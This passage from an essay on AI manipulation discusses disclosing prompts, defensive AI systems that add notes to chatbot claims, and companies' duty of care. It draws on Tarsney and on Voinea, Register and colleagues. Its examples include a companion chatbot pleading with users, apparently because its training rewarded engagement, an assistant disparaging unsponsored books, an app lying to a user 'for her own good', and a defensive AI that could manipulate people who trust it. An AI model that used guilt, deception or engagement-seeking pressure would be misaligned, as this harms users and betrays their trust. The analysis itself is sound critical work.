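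Disclosing the prompt would help the nurse less. If the companion pleads because its model was trained to keep people talking, the prompt might describe only a warm and affectionate friend. To reveal the cause, companies would also have to disclose what the training rewarded. This would help anyone applying Klenk's criterion, but companies may be even more reluctant to disclose it than their prompts.

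The other safeguard is a defensive system, a separate AI that checks other systems' statements and adds missing context. It could tell a voter which of a political chatbot's claims are false, or a buyer that the assistant criticises every book without a sponsor. Smith and colleagues' experiment suggests that such warnings can work, although their system could read the chatbot's plans. Warnings would probably help less against emotional pressure such as the companion's plea.

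Tarsney would train the defensive system by rewarding notes that move people towards the conclusions they reach after sustained inquiry. A less demanding method is to have evaluators investigate a statement themselves and then rate the notes. Either is better than using ratings from ordinary users, which could teach the system to flatter users. He would make the notes compulsory only with very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral, for instance if the feedback came from a random sample of the population. Otherwise, companies could adopt the notes as an industry standard, or charities could offer them as browser plug-ins.

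Tarsney calls this approach "minimal paternalism" because it answers misleading speech with more speech instead of banning it. He prefers notes on all AI content to notes only on content that a government or company dislikes. That is fairer, but people who see a note on everything may stop reading them. And if people trusted the defensive system as blindly as Tarsney trusts his navigation app, the system could easily manipulate them.

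Both safeguards depend on companies that regulators can watch. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record prompts and outputs and cut off customers who break the rules. Tarsney acknowledges that even basic labelling would be much harder to enforce for powerful models that anyone can download.

### When nobody intended the effect

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that companies can be morally responsible for harm that nobody there intended. They start from an ordinary duty of care, which requires people to avoid contributing to harm they can prevent if a reasonably prudent person could foresee it. They compare chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of suicides among young men who identified with its hero. Goethe could not see how each reader reacted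 or rewrite the copies already sold. A game developer can watch for harmful behaviour and change the rules, and a chatbot company can monitor individual conversations and update its system within days.

Voinea and colleagues argue that companies still bear responsibility when users help shape what a chatbot says, because the companies make it harder for users to remember that they are taking part in a fiction. The chatbot remembers past conversations, appears in what looks like an ordinary messaging app and may tell a user that it missed her when she didn't write. A company can predict that some users will become dependent on such a chatbot, even if it can't predict which ones.

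This seems right, and it also applies to the shop owner whose testing software installed the restarting countdown clock. Whether or not she counts as a manipulator, she could have foreseen that software that selects pages only by their sales might select a misleading one, and she could have checked. She owes it to her customers to review what the software has chosen and remove anything she couldn't defend. The same goes for a companion company whose data show that people stay longer after a plea, since it can hardly call the effect unforeseen once it has seen those figures.

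The European Commission also bases each company's responsibility on what it can foresee and control. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot should build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation, and the business that uses the chatbot must not bypass them. If a bookshop tells its assistant to disparage unsponsored books, the shop is more obviously at fault, but the provider could have trained the model to refuse. Neither company is responsible for harm due to events in a user's life that it could not have known about.

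Voinea and colleagues say that, among other precautions, companies should remind users that the chatbot is fictional, show them how much time they spend on it, test it for harmful behaviour before release and submit to outside audits. They say companies should also consider setting limits for minors and reducing the chatbot's use of memory and first-person language. If a chatbot still causes grave and repeated harm, they add, the company may have to withdraw it.

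Some of these measures have drawbacks. Monitoring conversations closely enough to spot dependence means reading what people tell a companion in confidence, and the resulting record of their weaknesses would be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them. Removing a companion's memory would take away something many users want, including those who know it is software. It would be better to start with training, because a company can stop rewarding its model for keeping people in a conversation without having access to their secrets, and doing so removes one of the most likely causes of the plea.

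The duty of care is a duty to prevent harm, so it doesn't explain the smoker's complaint that the app disrespected her by lying to her for her own good. A company can show its users respect without waiting for a law. It can tell its testers to report every reply that uses guilt, false urgency or invented evidence, whether or not it harmed anyone, and then change the training that produced those replies.
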